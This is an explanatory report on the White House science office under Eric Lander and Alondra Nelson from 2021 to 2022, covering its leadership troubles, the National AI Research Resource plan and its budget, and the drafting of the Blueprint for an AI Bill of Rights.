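# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, 2021 to 2022

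## Who ran the office, January 2021 to October 2022

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the president on science and technology and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In January 2021, President-elect Joe Biden chose the geneticist Eric Lander to lead it and gave the job a seat in the Cabinet for the first time. Lander resigned in February 2022, after White House investigators found that he had bullied his staff. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, one of his deputies, then ran the office until the engineer Arati Prabhakar took over as director on 3 October 2022.

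During those 20 months OSTP, a small office with few powers of its own, worked on two plans for artificial intelligence (AI). One was for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared supply of computing and data for researchers. The other became the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper on protecting people from harmful automated systems.

### What the office can and cannot do

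Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Richard Nixon had abolished the previous White House science advisory structure. OSTP advises the president. It also brings agencies together, chiefly through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that has coordinated science policy since 1993. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of the council's committees. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, is the clearest guide to the office's powers.

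OSTP also influences the budget. Each year it and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's spending proposal, send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities. OSTP advises the agencies while they draft their budgets, but it does not review the drafts before they go to OMB. When OMB examines them, OSTP comments on their quality and their fit with the president's priorities. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

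OSTP cannot regulate companies or spend at scale. Congress gave it about $6.7 million for the 2022 fiscal year, which covered an estimated 33 full-time posts, compared with about 450 at OMB. It borrows the rest of its staff. Some come on loan from other agencies, and others come from universities and nonprofits, often with an outside organization paying their salaries. Borrowed staff made up between half and two-thirds of the office under earlier presidents, and the Congressional Research Service judged the share to be similar under Biden. A staff list from October 2022 had 136 names.

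OSTP works largely through documents, which differ in whom they bind. A statute binds everyone it covers, including private companies, until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has to rest on powers the president already holds, and the next president can revoke it. An OMB memorandum instructs agencies on how to carry out a law or presidential policy, and it also binds only the agencies. OSTP can publish white papers on its own authority, but they bind nobody. It needs Congress, the president or OMB to issue the other kinds of document.

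### Cabinet rank and the wait for Lander

Biden announced his choice of Lander on 15 January 2021, five days before the inauguration. Lander had helped lead the Human Genome Project and was the founding director of the Broad Institute, a large genetics research centre in Massachusetts. He had also co-chaired President Barack Obama's council of outside science advisers while Biden was vice president.

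The American Cabinet advises the president and consists of the vice president, the heads of the 15 departments and anyone else the president adds. Lander's seat brought him access and standing but did not change OSTP's legal powers. He also held the title of assistant to the president, which gave him more direct access to the Oval Office, according to Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*. Cabinet rank could in principle have helped him as OSTP director, because the director's influence comes mainly through the budget and the Cabinet has a part in the last round of budget decisions.

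Some scientists disliked giving the science adviser a higher rank. Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist of Quebec, argued in Science|Business' *Biden science adviser resigns amid claims of workplace bullying* (2022) that a science adviser should be close to elected leaders "but also at some distance". The same article partly attributed Lander's later resignation to colleagues elsewhere in the administration who thought he was encroaching on their responsibilities. The higher rank may have made those disputes more likely.

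Along with the job came an assignment. Biden (2021), in *A Letter to Dr. Eric S. Lander, the President's Science Advisor*, recalled that President Franklin Roosevelt had put four questions to his own science adviser, Vannevar Bush, in 1944, and that Bush's reply had led to the National Science Foundation. Biden asked five:

1. What can the pandemic teach the country about meeting its public health needs?
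2. How can breakthroughs in science address climate change and create jobs as well?
3. How can the United States lead in the technologies of the future, especially in competition with China?
4. How can all Americans share in the benefits of science and technology?
5. How can the country keep its science healthy in the long term?

Biden named AI only in the question about competition with China, where he listed it with synthetic biology as a technology that could affect jobs, equity and national security.

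Biden made Nelson the first deputy director for science and society, a post that corresponded to the question about who shares in the benefits. Her job was to bring social science, and attention to inequality in particular, into federal science policy. Nelson was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had headed the Social Science Research Council, and had written on genetics, race and the social effects of new technology. The Blueprint later came from this part of the office.

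Senators held up Lander's nomination for months while they sought more information about his meetings with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, as PBS's *Senate confirms geneticist Eric Lander as Biden science adviser* reported. Lander said he had met Epstein only briefly. At the hearing on 29 April 2021, Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, criticised Lander's 2016 history of the gene-editing technique CRISPR for playing down the work of two women, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later won a Nobel Prize for it. She also criticised him for toasting James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, despite knowing of Watson's racist and sexist remarks. Lander admitted misjudgment in both cases and promised to put equity at the centre of his work. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021), he also promised to sell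 any investments that posed a conflict and to stay out of decisions about funding for the Broad Institute.

The Senate confirmed Lander by voice vote on 28 May, and Vice President Kamala Harris swore him in on 2 June. Until then, Kei Koizumi, a science-policy specialist, was acting director, according to *Kei Koizumi*, a George Washington University faculty profile. But Lander had been working full time at OSTP as a paid consultant since January. The law allows a nominee to do this but limits what the nominee may decide, and the first complaint against Lander concerned those limits.

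### The bullying case

The complaint came from Rachel Wallace, a civil servant of 21 years who had been the office's general counsel since August 2020. By her account in *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office* (Pager, 2022), she told the White House Counsel's Office on 3 February 2021, two weeks into the administration, that Lander was disparaging staff and ignoring the restrictions on consultants. She went back in June, after he had been sworn in, and reported that he was yelling at minority staff, treating women with disrespect and pressing people, especially women, to return to the office. Four months later, she said, the lawyers told her they considered the matter closed. Lander had her demoted to deputy counsel.

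The White House opened an investigation that autumn under its Safe and Respectful Workplace Policy and finished it in December. The findings are public only because someone leaked a recording of a staff briefing to Alex Thompson, a reporter at Politico. *Science Advisor Eric Lander Resigns in Disgrace* (Thomas, 2022) summarises Thompson's story. The investigators concluded that Lander had broken the policy, and they found that several women had complained to colleagues that he spoke to them demeaningly in front of others. They did not find Wallace's demotion "procedurally improper", but they did find that Lander had punished her by shutting her out of meetings and assignments. They found no sex discrimination.

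The remedies were light. The roughly 140 people at OSTP, including those Lander had mistreated, had to take training on the policy. Lander had to hold more meetings with subordinates, such as informal lunches, and the White House would review his behaviour again after 30 to 45 days.

Fourteen current and former staff members then gave Thompson first-hand accounts. They said Lander shouted, insulted people and questioned them on subjects outside their field until they admitted ignorance. He did this to both men and women, though six of the 14 said he seemed to enjoy embarrassing women in front of others. One staff member recalled him saying after an outburst, "I hate that I do it." Eight said the sanctions were inadequate.

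On Friday 4 February 2022, shortly before publication, Lander sent the staff an apology for speaking to some of them in a "disrespectful or demeaning way" and promised to do better. Wallace was so disgusted by the message that she went on the record, telling Politico that Lander had retaliated against people who spoke up. She said he had mocked them, taken away their duties and driven some of them out.

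Politico published its story early on Monday 7 February. Biden had told his appointees on his first day in office that if he heard any of them treat a colleague with disrespect, "I will fire you on the spot". But for most of Monday his staff defended keeping Lander. An OSTP spokesperson pointed to "corrective actions" and to the absence of any finding of sex discrimination, according to E&E News' *Biden science adviser apologizes for workplace behavior*. Jen Psaki, the press secretary, said that Biden's promise had led to the policy Lander broke, and that the White House was monitoring his conduct.

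The defence lasted less than a day. The American Association for the Advancement of Science withdrew its invitation for Lander to speak at its annual meeting. The Democratic chair of the House science committee and its senior Republican jointly asked for the investigators' report (Johnson and Lucas, 2022). Lander resigned that evening and said he would leave by 18 February. In his resignation letter, quoted in NHPR's *Top White House science adviser announces resignation after reports of bullying* (2022), he wrote, "I am devastated that I caused hurt to past and present colleagues." He added that he had crossed a line with both men and women, and that "it is my fault and my responsibility".

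The White House had known about the findings since December and had decided that Lander could stay. But on 7 February the findings became public.

Wallace did not get her old job back. In March the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a complaint for her and several anonymous colleagues with the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal employees. They alleged that Lander had made hiring and management decisions before the Senate confirmed him, and that other managers had helped him. Lander's lawyer replied that Lander had acted lawfully throughout and that the White House had cleared him over Wallace's reassignment.

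### Eric Schmidt and the office's payroll

The March complaint also concerned outside pay. Wallace had warned that staff were taking it while working at the White House, and on 28 March Politico reported that some of it came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets certain outside bodies, such as universities and some nonprofits, lend people to the government and keep paying them. Schmidt Futures could not use the law itself because it is a limited liability company. Instead, it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, which placed fellows in agencies through a programme called the Day One Project. Senator Grassley, a Republican who later asked OSTP for its records, described the best-documented case (Grassley 2023). In August 2021 an OSTP manager wrote in an email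 that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former Biden adviser. Aidinoff spent six weeks at OSTP as a fellow, and the fellowship ended when he became acting chief of staff.

Politico found one other OSTP official whose salary came indirectly from Schmidt. Two more worked part time at the Broad Institute. Schmidt chaired the institute's board and gave it $150 million in 2021. The office's lawyers had urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

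Wallace saw a conflict of interest because Schmidt had financial stakes in fields that OSTP worked on, most plainly AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group critical of Schmidt, lists his holdings in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, in Abacus.AI, and in a company combining AI with quantum technology. Schmidt had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Congress to spend far more on AI. OSTP helped set federal research priorities and housed the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates the government's AI work. People whose salaries came from Schmidt's money could therefore have been shaping policy in a market where he was an investor.

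In March, a White House official denied any breach of the ethics rules, saying that Congress had provided several ways to bring in outside staff and that ethics lawyers had approved these arrangements. Wallace, one of the office's own lawyers, had advised the opposite. In December 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt's money had helped pay more than two dozen officials across the administration. Both sides replied again, and The Washington Times (2022) carried their statements. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and that the fellows worked for the public's benefit, not his. The White House denied that he influenced policy.

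None of the critics identified an AI decision that Schmidt's money had changed, and the known sums at OSTP were small. They worried that an office that could pay for 33 posts but needed four times as many people would depend on whoever was willing to fund the rest. In AI policy, those funders are often investors in AI.

### Nelson, Collins and the handover to Prabhakar

On 16 February 2022 Biden divided Lander's job between two temporary appointees. The White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022) announced that Nelson would run OSTP and that Francis Collins, who had just retired after 12 years as director of the National Institutes of Health, would serve as science adviser and co-chair the president's council of outside advisers.

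The stated reason for the split was that OSTP needed strong leadership and that Biden wanted close attention to a new health research agency and to the Cancer Moonshot, his programme to cut cancer deaths. Lander had been leading both projects, and Collins had the background for them. Neal Lane, who had been President Bill Clinton's science adviser, objected to the split as anything more than a temporary measure. He told the journal Nature that the director "has always been, and should continue to be, the president's science adviser" because no other agency can advise on the whole of science. Nelson ran the office without the title of science adviser, which Lander had held. She was not formally acting director either; her title was deputy director "performing the duties of" the director.

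Some Republicans in Congress opposed the choice. On 3 March, House Oversight Committee Republicans (2022) wrote to Nelson, citing whistleblower allegations that she and other senior managers had been complicit in Lander's behaviour and that she had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for official business, possibly in breach of federal records law. They attributed the specific acts of abuse in the letter, such as yelling at staff and mocking the politics of career employees, to unnamed members of the leadership and not to Nelson. A week later, House Oversight Committee Republicans (2022) complained that the White House had still not answered requests for the investigators' report. The charge of complicity is hard to judge without that report. Politico had quoted the investigators as finding disrespect by "Dr. Lander and OSTP leadership", so the problem apparently went beyond Lander,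 but no public finding names Nelson.

Nelson's agenda ran across all six of the office's policy teams, from clean energy and pandemic preparedness to what was then called a bill of rights for an automated society. Her decision with the widest reach was a memorandum of 25 August 2022, which told every federal agency that funds research to make the resulting articles and certain underlying data freely available as soon as the articles are published. The previous policy, from 2013, had covered only the larger funders and had let publishers charge for access for a year. Thomas (2022), in *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director*, noted that agencies had until 2026 to comply and that the change set off intense speculation about the business of scientific publishing. The memorandum is a good example of how OSTP works through other agencies. The office had no grants to attach conditions to, so it relied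 on the agencies that did to write the new rule into their own policies.

Biden nominated Prabhakar in June. She had led the National Institute of Standards and Technology under Clinton and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency under Obama. Schmidt came up again at her hearing, when Senator Roger Wicker pointed out that Schmidt Futures had supported a nonprofit she founded. Prabhakar agreed that it was important to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and said of the office's troubles that "people will be my first priority". The Senate confirmed her on 22 September by 56 votes to 40, after Republicans had questioned her written answers on abortion-related issues. Biden made her director, science adviser and a member of the Cabinet, reuniting the roles Lander had held.

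Counting from the inauguration to Prabhakar's arrival, the office had a Senate-confirmed director for well under half the time.

| Head of OSTP | Period | Days | Confirmed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kei Koizumi (acting) | 20 January to 2 June 2021 | 133 | No |
| Eric Lander | 2 June 2021 to 18 February 2022 | 261 | Yes |
| Alondra Nelson (performing the duties) | 18 February to 3 October 2022 | 227 | No |

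OSTP had a Senate-confirmed director for 261 of the 621 days, or about eight and a half months of the twenty. The law also provides for a chief technology officer and up to four associate directors, all subject to Senate confirmation, and those posts were all still empty in February 2023. The technology officer's team, which included the National AI Initiative Office, had been working under deputies. Nelson returned to her deputy post when Prabhakar arrived, and OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the next day.

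## The federal AI office and the plan for a national research resource

Before Biden took office, Congress asked for a plan for a shared National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), but did not order anyone to build it. The request was in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that winter's defence bill. The act also set up a programme to coordinate the government's AI research.

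### The Act and the new office

Much of the Act turned existing policy into law. According to the White House, Congress made permanent the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had brought together senior officials from different agencies since 2018. It also gave a legal basis to the AI research institutes that the government had announced in 2020 and to a yearly tally of federal spending on AI research. Congress added two new tasks, developing a framework for assessing the risks of AI and preparing the NAIRR plan.

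The Trump administration opened the National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP on 12 January 2021, eight days before Biden's inauguration. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist and deputy US chief technology officer, became its founding director, as FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* reported. The office had to carry out the national AI strategy and serve as the contact point for agencies, companies and universities.

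Parker stayed on under Biden. Her office coordinated AI research that other agencies paid for and helped compile the yearly tally of their spending. Eleven departments, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA reported spending on AI research. NSF and the departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services each put more than $200 million into it in the 2022 fiscal year. These figures appear in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final report of the NAIRR Task Force, which planned the research resource.

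In June 2021 the White House also promised a separate National AI Advisory Committee to advise on almost all other AI issues, including jobs, education, law, safety and cooperation with other countries.

### Eighteen months of planning

OSTP and NSF launched the NAIRR Task Force on 10 June 2021. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organizations. Parker and an NSF official co-chaired it. The members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Andrew Moore, a vice president in Google's cloud business; and Dan Stanzione, who ran the supercomputing centre at the University of Texas at Austin.

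Congress had asked whether a shared resource was feasible and advisable, and how the government should run, secure and pay for one. The task force concluded that it was both feasible and advisable. It argued that big technology companies, rich universities and national laboratories had most of the computing and data that AI research now needed, and that researchers were leaving universities to get access to them. It cited estimates that training a language model with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, cost about $50,000, and that training one with 1.5 billion cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

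The members held 11 public meetings, all online, seven before the interim report of May 2022 and four after it. They also asked twice for written comments. The first request, in July 2021, drew 84 responses, and the second, on the interim report, drew 24. Eight people spoke at a listening session in June 2022, which was scheduled for two hours and ended after 55 minutes.

Parker stepped down as co-chair in August 2022 and had also left the AI office by the time of the final report. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy adviser in the office, replaced her. Like the rest of OSTP, the task force relied on staff borrowed from other organisations. Ten of the 12 staff and contributors it credited came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

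The White House had promised the final report for November 2022. The members were still debating it in late October. They voted on it on 13 January 2023 and published it on 24 January, by which time Prabhakar was running OSTP.

### Who would use it and who would run it

The NAIRR Task Force designed the resource for U.S.-based researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits, government bodies and federally funded laboratories. Small companies would qualify if they held certain federal research grants. Researchers at larger companies would get limited access, and only for work in the public interest.

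Users would pay for computing with credits. Some would receive credits along with a federal research grant, and others would apply to the NAIRR directly. A teacher who needed about $1,000 worth of computing for a class would fill in a short form and hear back within two weeks. Larger requests would go to expert panels that met every quarter. Anyone who needed still more might be able to buy it.

The members considered putting a single agency in charge. They decided against it because the agency would probably favour researchers in its own field, and they divided the work instead:

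- A steering committee of deputy and assistant secretaries from the agencies involved would set the direction. The director of the National AI Initiative Office would chair it.
- One agency would house the programme, with an office of eight to ten federal staff. A majority of the task force, but not all of it, wanted this to be NSF.
- An Operating Entity, an independent body outside government, would run the NAIRR from day to day. It would build the website through which people applied for and used computing, write the rules and support the users.
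- Outside resource providers, such as universities, federal laboratories and companies, would supply the computers, data and training.

This arrangement would have given Parker's old office a much larger role. Its director would have chaired the committee that chose the Operating Entity and the providers, though the money would still have gone to other agencies.

The resource would have two zones. The open zone would serve ordinary research and teaching and was meant to be easy to use. The secure zone would hold legally protected data, such as medical records and confidential government statistics, and only approved people could use it for approved projects. The task force expected the resource to open with only public data, since the legal work on sensitive data would take longer. Every user would have to take yearly training on privacy and civil rights, in line with the Blueprint for an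 AI Bill of Rights.

The task force set out four phases. In the first year, Congress would authorise and fund the NAIRR, and the agencies would choose the Operating Entity, which would then hire staff and sign up providers in the second phase. Researchers could first use the system in the third phase, which would begin no later than 21 months after the start, and full operation would follow by the fourth year. Since researchers needed computing sooner, the task force also suggested a temporary pilot on existing machines, which would wind down once the full system was running.

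At the start, the NAIRR was to offer 48 to 60 million hours a year on machines with four graphics processors each, enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours apiece. At full size it would offer three times as much. The task force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

### The $2.6 billion budget

Most of the money would go to the resource providers. Because AI computers become outdated quickly, the NAIRR Task Force proposed a new round of awards worth $750 million every two years. Each award would last six years, so a third of the equipment would be replaced every two years. Three rounds would total $2.25 billion. The Operating Entity would cost between $55 million and $65 million in a normal year and somewhat more in its first. An outside evaluator would cost $5 million a year.

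| Item | Per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $70 million in year one, then $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million in year one, then $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The task force put the total at about $2.6 billion. It started with one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Demand had exceeded supply, and the task force calculated that meeting all of it would have cost more than $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53,000 each. It then allowed for growth in the number of AI researchers and added the cost of data, software and training.

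At $53,000 a person, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 users over six years, but the task force wanted the full system to be able to serve 150,000, including students. The plan could work only if computing became much cheaper or most users needed far less of it than researchers had in the past. Both were plausible, since hardware improves and a student taking a course uses little computing.

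### Would it pay the companies it was meant to offset?

The sharpest criticism came in response to the first request for comments. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to recommend against building the resource. They agreed that a few companies controlled the computing behind AI, but they thought that for years to come the government could get computing on that scale only by licensing it from those companies. Public money would then expand the companies' business and make them harder to regulate.

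As evidence, the two institutes pointed to the idea's backers. John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford institute that had campaigned for the resource, had told the journal Science that a purpose-built supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years" and that commercial cloud companies were doing the innovation. Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, also supported the resource. The two institutes wanted Congress to spend the money on scholarships and on research into AI's harms, much of which needs no large computers.

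The NAIRR Task Force listened to people close to both institutes. Danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke at its December 2021 meeting, and members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now. The final design also addressed part of the institutes' objection. It combined university machines, federal laboratories and commercial clouds, with at least 18 providers and no award above $200 million. The task force expected universities to help run the system. Stanzione's centre in Texas was already running large public machines, so the institutes were wrong to rule out suppliers other than the big companies.

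The task force set no limit on the share of the $2.25 billion that cloud companies could win. The big providers might have received a small part of it or most of it, depending on the outcome of each round of awards. The task force also told the Operating Entity to negotiate at least one contract with a public cloud company, and suggested as models two existing federal programmes that give researchers access to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Companies could contribute computing or software in return for their own access to the NAIRR.

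The task force largely left unanswered the institutes' wider argument that control over AI mattered more than access to computing. It proposed an ethics board and welcomed research on AI's effects on society. It did not consider funding that research instead of the computers, and could hardly have done so, since Congress had asked it to plan a computing resource.

### The pilot and the operations centre

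Congress did not pass the law that the plan needed for its first phase. NSF still launched a pilot in January 2024, which Axios (2024) described as a two-year project to provide computing power, data, software and training. Participating companies included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Their role gives some support to the concerns of AI Now and Data & Society, because researchers who learn on a company's tools may keep depending on them. But a company that lends computing is not being paid for it as the institutes feared, and the pilot also used federal and university machines.

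The task force had meant the pilot to fill a gap until the full system opened, but the pilot continued without it. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, that the pilot served about 900 research teams and groups of educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. Even if each team had ten members, that would be 9,000 people, compared with the 50,000 the task force had hoped to serve at the start.

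The pilot was to end in January 2026, but the second Trump administration kept the NAIRR going. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the resource to build more partnerships with companies. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre and gave the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to run it, with the Texas centre as partner. Stanzione of the Texas centre and Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, had both sat on the task force behind the original plan.

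The operations centre has much the same job as the Operating Entity. It will coordinate providers, build a single national website, train and support users, and take over suitable parts of the pilot. But its award works out at $7 million a year, while the task force had budgeted about $60 million a year for the Operating Entity, or $310 million over five years. The task force had set aside $55 million over those years just for the website and for connecting the providers' systems, which is more than the centre's entire award.

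Some of the difference is a saving, because the Texas centre will build the website from software it already has and the two centres have worked together for years. But most of it probably reflects a smaller resource. The task force assumed that running such a system costs about a fifth as much as the computing itself. At that ratio, $7 million a year would run a system with about $35 million worth of computing, less than a tenth of the $375 million in the plan.

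The aims have also changed. The task force wanted more innovation, a more diverse group of researchers, more capacity and more trustworthy AI. It also wanted the Operating Entity to build diversity and equal access into all its work. Bruch lists the current aims as faster discovery, a larger trained workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress on making AI understandable, secure and trustworthy. The list no longer includes the diversity of researchers. The centre still intends to find out what keeps people from using AI in research, so some of the original purpose may remain.

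### The CREATE AI Act and the money for computing

Congress has not yet passed a law establishing the NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act would do so, and it has had bipartisan support for years. The House science committee approved a version in September 2024, but it did not become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the current bill in March 2025, and it now has 34 co-sponsors, most of them Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*.

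The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Obernolte told colleagues that without a public resource, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). AI Now and Data & Society had shared this worry but reached the opposite conclusion. The technology companies do not seem to see the bill as a threat. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists three endorsements, including one from the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents these companies.

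The full House had not voted on the bill by early September. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped it would vote before this Congress ends, according to her office. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Obernolte has also put the NAIRR into a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft may not pass any sooner, because it would also override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious.

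A law would give the NAIRR some protection, because NSF can currently reshape or end it much as it can any other programme. From April 2025, NSF cancelled large numbers of grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive noted that some of these grants were for work on AI.

But Congress funds programmes separately from authorising them, through its yearly spending bills, and the task force had asked for both authorisation and money. The committee's vote provided no money, and the $35 million award pays for coordination and support, not a new generation of computers. The centre will therefore depend on the machines that agencies, universities and companies are willing to share. The task force had wanted a first round of $750 million to buy new ones.

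## Writing the AI Bill of Rights, October 2021 to October 2022

OSTP's other AI plan began on 8 October 2021, four months after the NAIRR Task Force started work, with an article by Lander and Nelson in the technology magazine WIRED. They argued that the country needed a new "bill of rights" to protect Americans from powerful technologies, as the original had protected them from the powerful government they had just created. They said OSTP would develop it over the coming months.

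The name "Bill of Rights" was a familiar political label, and Nelson was not proposing to amend the Constitution. In a 2026 podcast interview, 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9*, she traced the name to earlier lists of rights, mentioning the Patient's Bill of Rights that accompanied Obama's health reform and a consumer bill of rights that she associated with the campaigner Ralph Nader.

### The WIRED article

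Most of the harms that Lander and Nelson listed came from the data developers used to train their systems. Some data left people out, so voice assistants could not understand Southern accents, facial recognition led to wrongful arrests, and a medical algorithm understated kidney disease in African Americans, which kept some from getting transplants. Other data recorded past prejudice, which the systems then repeated. A hiring tool that learned from a company's existing staff might reject well-qualified women programmers, and a mortgage algorithm might penalise applicants for living in zip codes that correlate with race and poverty.

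Lander and Nelson also raised privacy concerns, for example about webcams that monitor students during online exams. They blamed many of the AI failures in the United States on unsuitable data, incomplete auditing and a lack of diverse perspectives among developers.

Lander and Nelson suggested four rights as a starting point for discussion:

- to know when AI plays a part in decisions that bear on your civil rights or liberties, and what part it plays;
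- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work;
- to have meaningful recourse if an algorithm harms you.

They wrote that listing the rights was "just a first step". The federal government could then refuse to buy products that violated them, require its contractors to use technology that complied, or adopt new laws and regulations to fill the gaps. States could do the same.

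### A year of consultation

OSTP started with biometrics, the measurement of people's bodies and behaviour. Public debate had centred on facial recognition, especially its use by the police. OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021), published the same day as the article, also covered systems said to infer a person's emotions, attention or intentions. Employers, for example, were using face and voice analysis to judge whether applicants were trustworthy, and schools were using it to check whether students were concentrating. OSTP wanted evidence on whether such systems worked, whom they helped or harmed, and how organisations controlled them.

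By mid-January 2022, OSTP's request for information had drawn 130 responses totaling more than 1,000 pages. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022), of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, counted 47 from industry, 38 from nonprofits and advocacy groups, and 26 from universities in *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information*. They did not check the claims in the responses. Respondents of all kinds advised the government to write rules for particular uses rather than particular technologies, and OSTP later took a similar approach in the Blueprint.

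The institute also ran two online listening sessions in November 2021, where members of the public could speak for two minutes at a time. One speaker described ride-share drivers who could not log in to work because facial recognition failed in poor light. Industry sent the most people, 71, but advocacy groups supplied 28 of the 53 speakers. Olszewski and colleagues put total attendance at 225, while OSTP reported "upwards of 300" in the Blueprint's appendix. OSTP may have counted people who came to both sessions twice.

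OSTP also held six panel discussions with outside partners, on consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* reported that the panellists differed on whether automation was the problem. Frida Polli, who ran the hiring-software company pymetrics, argued that algorithms could treat applicants more fairly than the standardised tests employers already used. Sean Malinowski, a former chief of detectives in Los Angeles, argued that automated systems could likewise make policing fairer by leaving less to officers' discretion. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers thought that rules for police technology were "not going to ever address the underlying issues". She wanted policymakers to ask first whether technology could solve the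 problem.

More than 50 organisations met OSTP privately, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, civil rights groups and groups representing warehouse workers.

OSTP spent much of the year on talks within the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked on the text at OSTP until August 2022, told Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that his team had tried out its ideas on agencies as it wrote, and that it took time to make everyone in government comfortable with the result. Nelson said in her launch speech, published by the White House, that more than 30 agencies and parts of agencies took part. She led the drafting and the review by other agencies, according to the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*. Lander had resigned in February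 2022, four months into the work.

### What the Blueprint covers

OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, the day after Nelson's period as acting head ended. It runs to 73 pages, of which the five principles take up three and the technical companion about 40. The companion explains why each principle matters, what people should expect of automated systems, and where those expectations are already being met.

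The principles apply to any system that meets two conditions:

1. It is an automated system, meaning that it uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people.
2. It could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities, or their access to critical resources or services.

Web hosting fails the first condition, because OSTP excluded "passive computing infrastructure" that plays no part in decisions. A system that recommends films meets the first condition but would probably fail the second, while software that screens prospective tenants meets both.

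OSTP chose "automated systems" over "AI" because definitions of AI keep changing and simpler tools can do the same harm. Another reason, Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix, was that an organisation can call logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, AI when it wants to sell a product and something else when it wants to avoid questions. He had already faced an argument over definitions in the biometrics consultation, when some people objected that OSTP had not used theirs. He thought the European Union was making a big mistake by trying to define AI in its planned law.

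The two conditions avoid that argument but create another about which effects are meaningful. OSTP gave dozens of examples, including ankle monitors, plagiarism detectors, home valuations and electrical grid controls, but set no threshold for a meaningful effect. It did ask that the protections be proportionate to the possible harm.

OSTP also defined algorithmic discrimination broadly. It occurs when an automated system contributes to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of their race, sex, religion, age, disability or other legally protected characteristics. Because the definition includes impacts, it covers discrimination that the developer did not intend. OSTP wrote that such discrimination may break the law, depending on the circumstances. It did not define "unjustified", and it left the organisation responsible for a system to document any disparity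 and its reasons for continuing to use the system.

### The five principles in practice

The first principle is that systems should be safe and effective. Developers should consult the people a system will affect, then test it in conditions as close as possible to real use. They should compare it with whatever it would replace, often a human decision, and be willing not to launch it. The organisation using it should keep checking its accuracy while it is in use and put someone in charge who is senior enough to withdraw it. Independent evaluators, including researchers and journalists, should get access that nobody can revoke without good reason.

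To prevent algorithmic discrimination, developers should look for proxies, such as a zip code that stands in for race. They should also test how the system treats different groups and choose the least harmful of several versions. One health algorithm described in the companion used patients' past medical costs to predict their future needs. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. Researchers reduced the bias by using other measures, such as active chronic conditions. One of the researchers, Ziad Obermeyer, spoke on OSTP's health panel.

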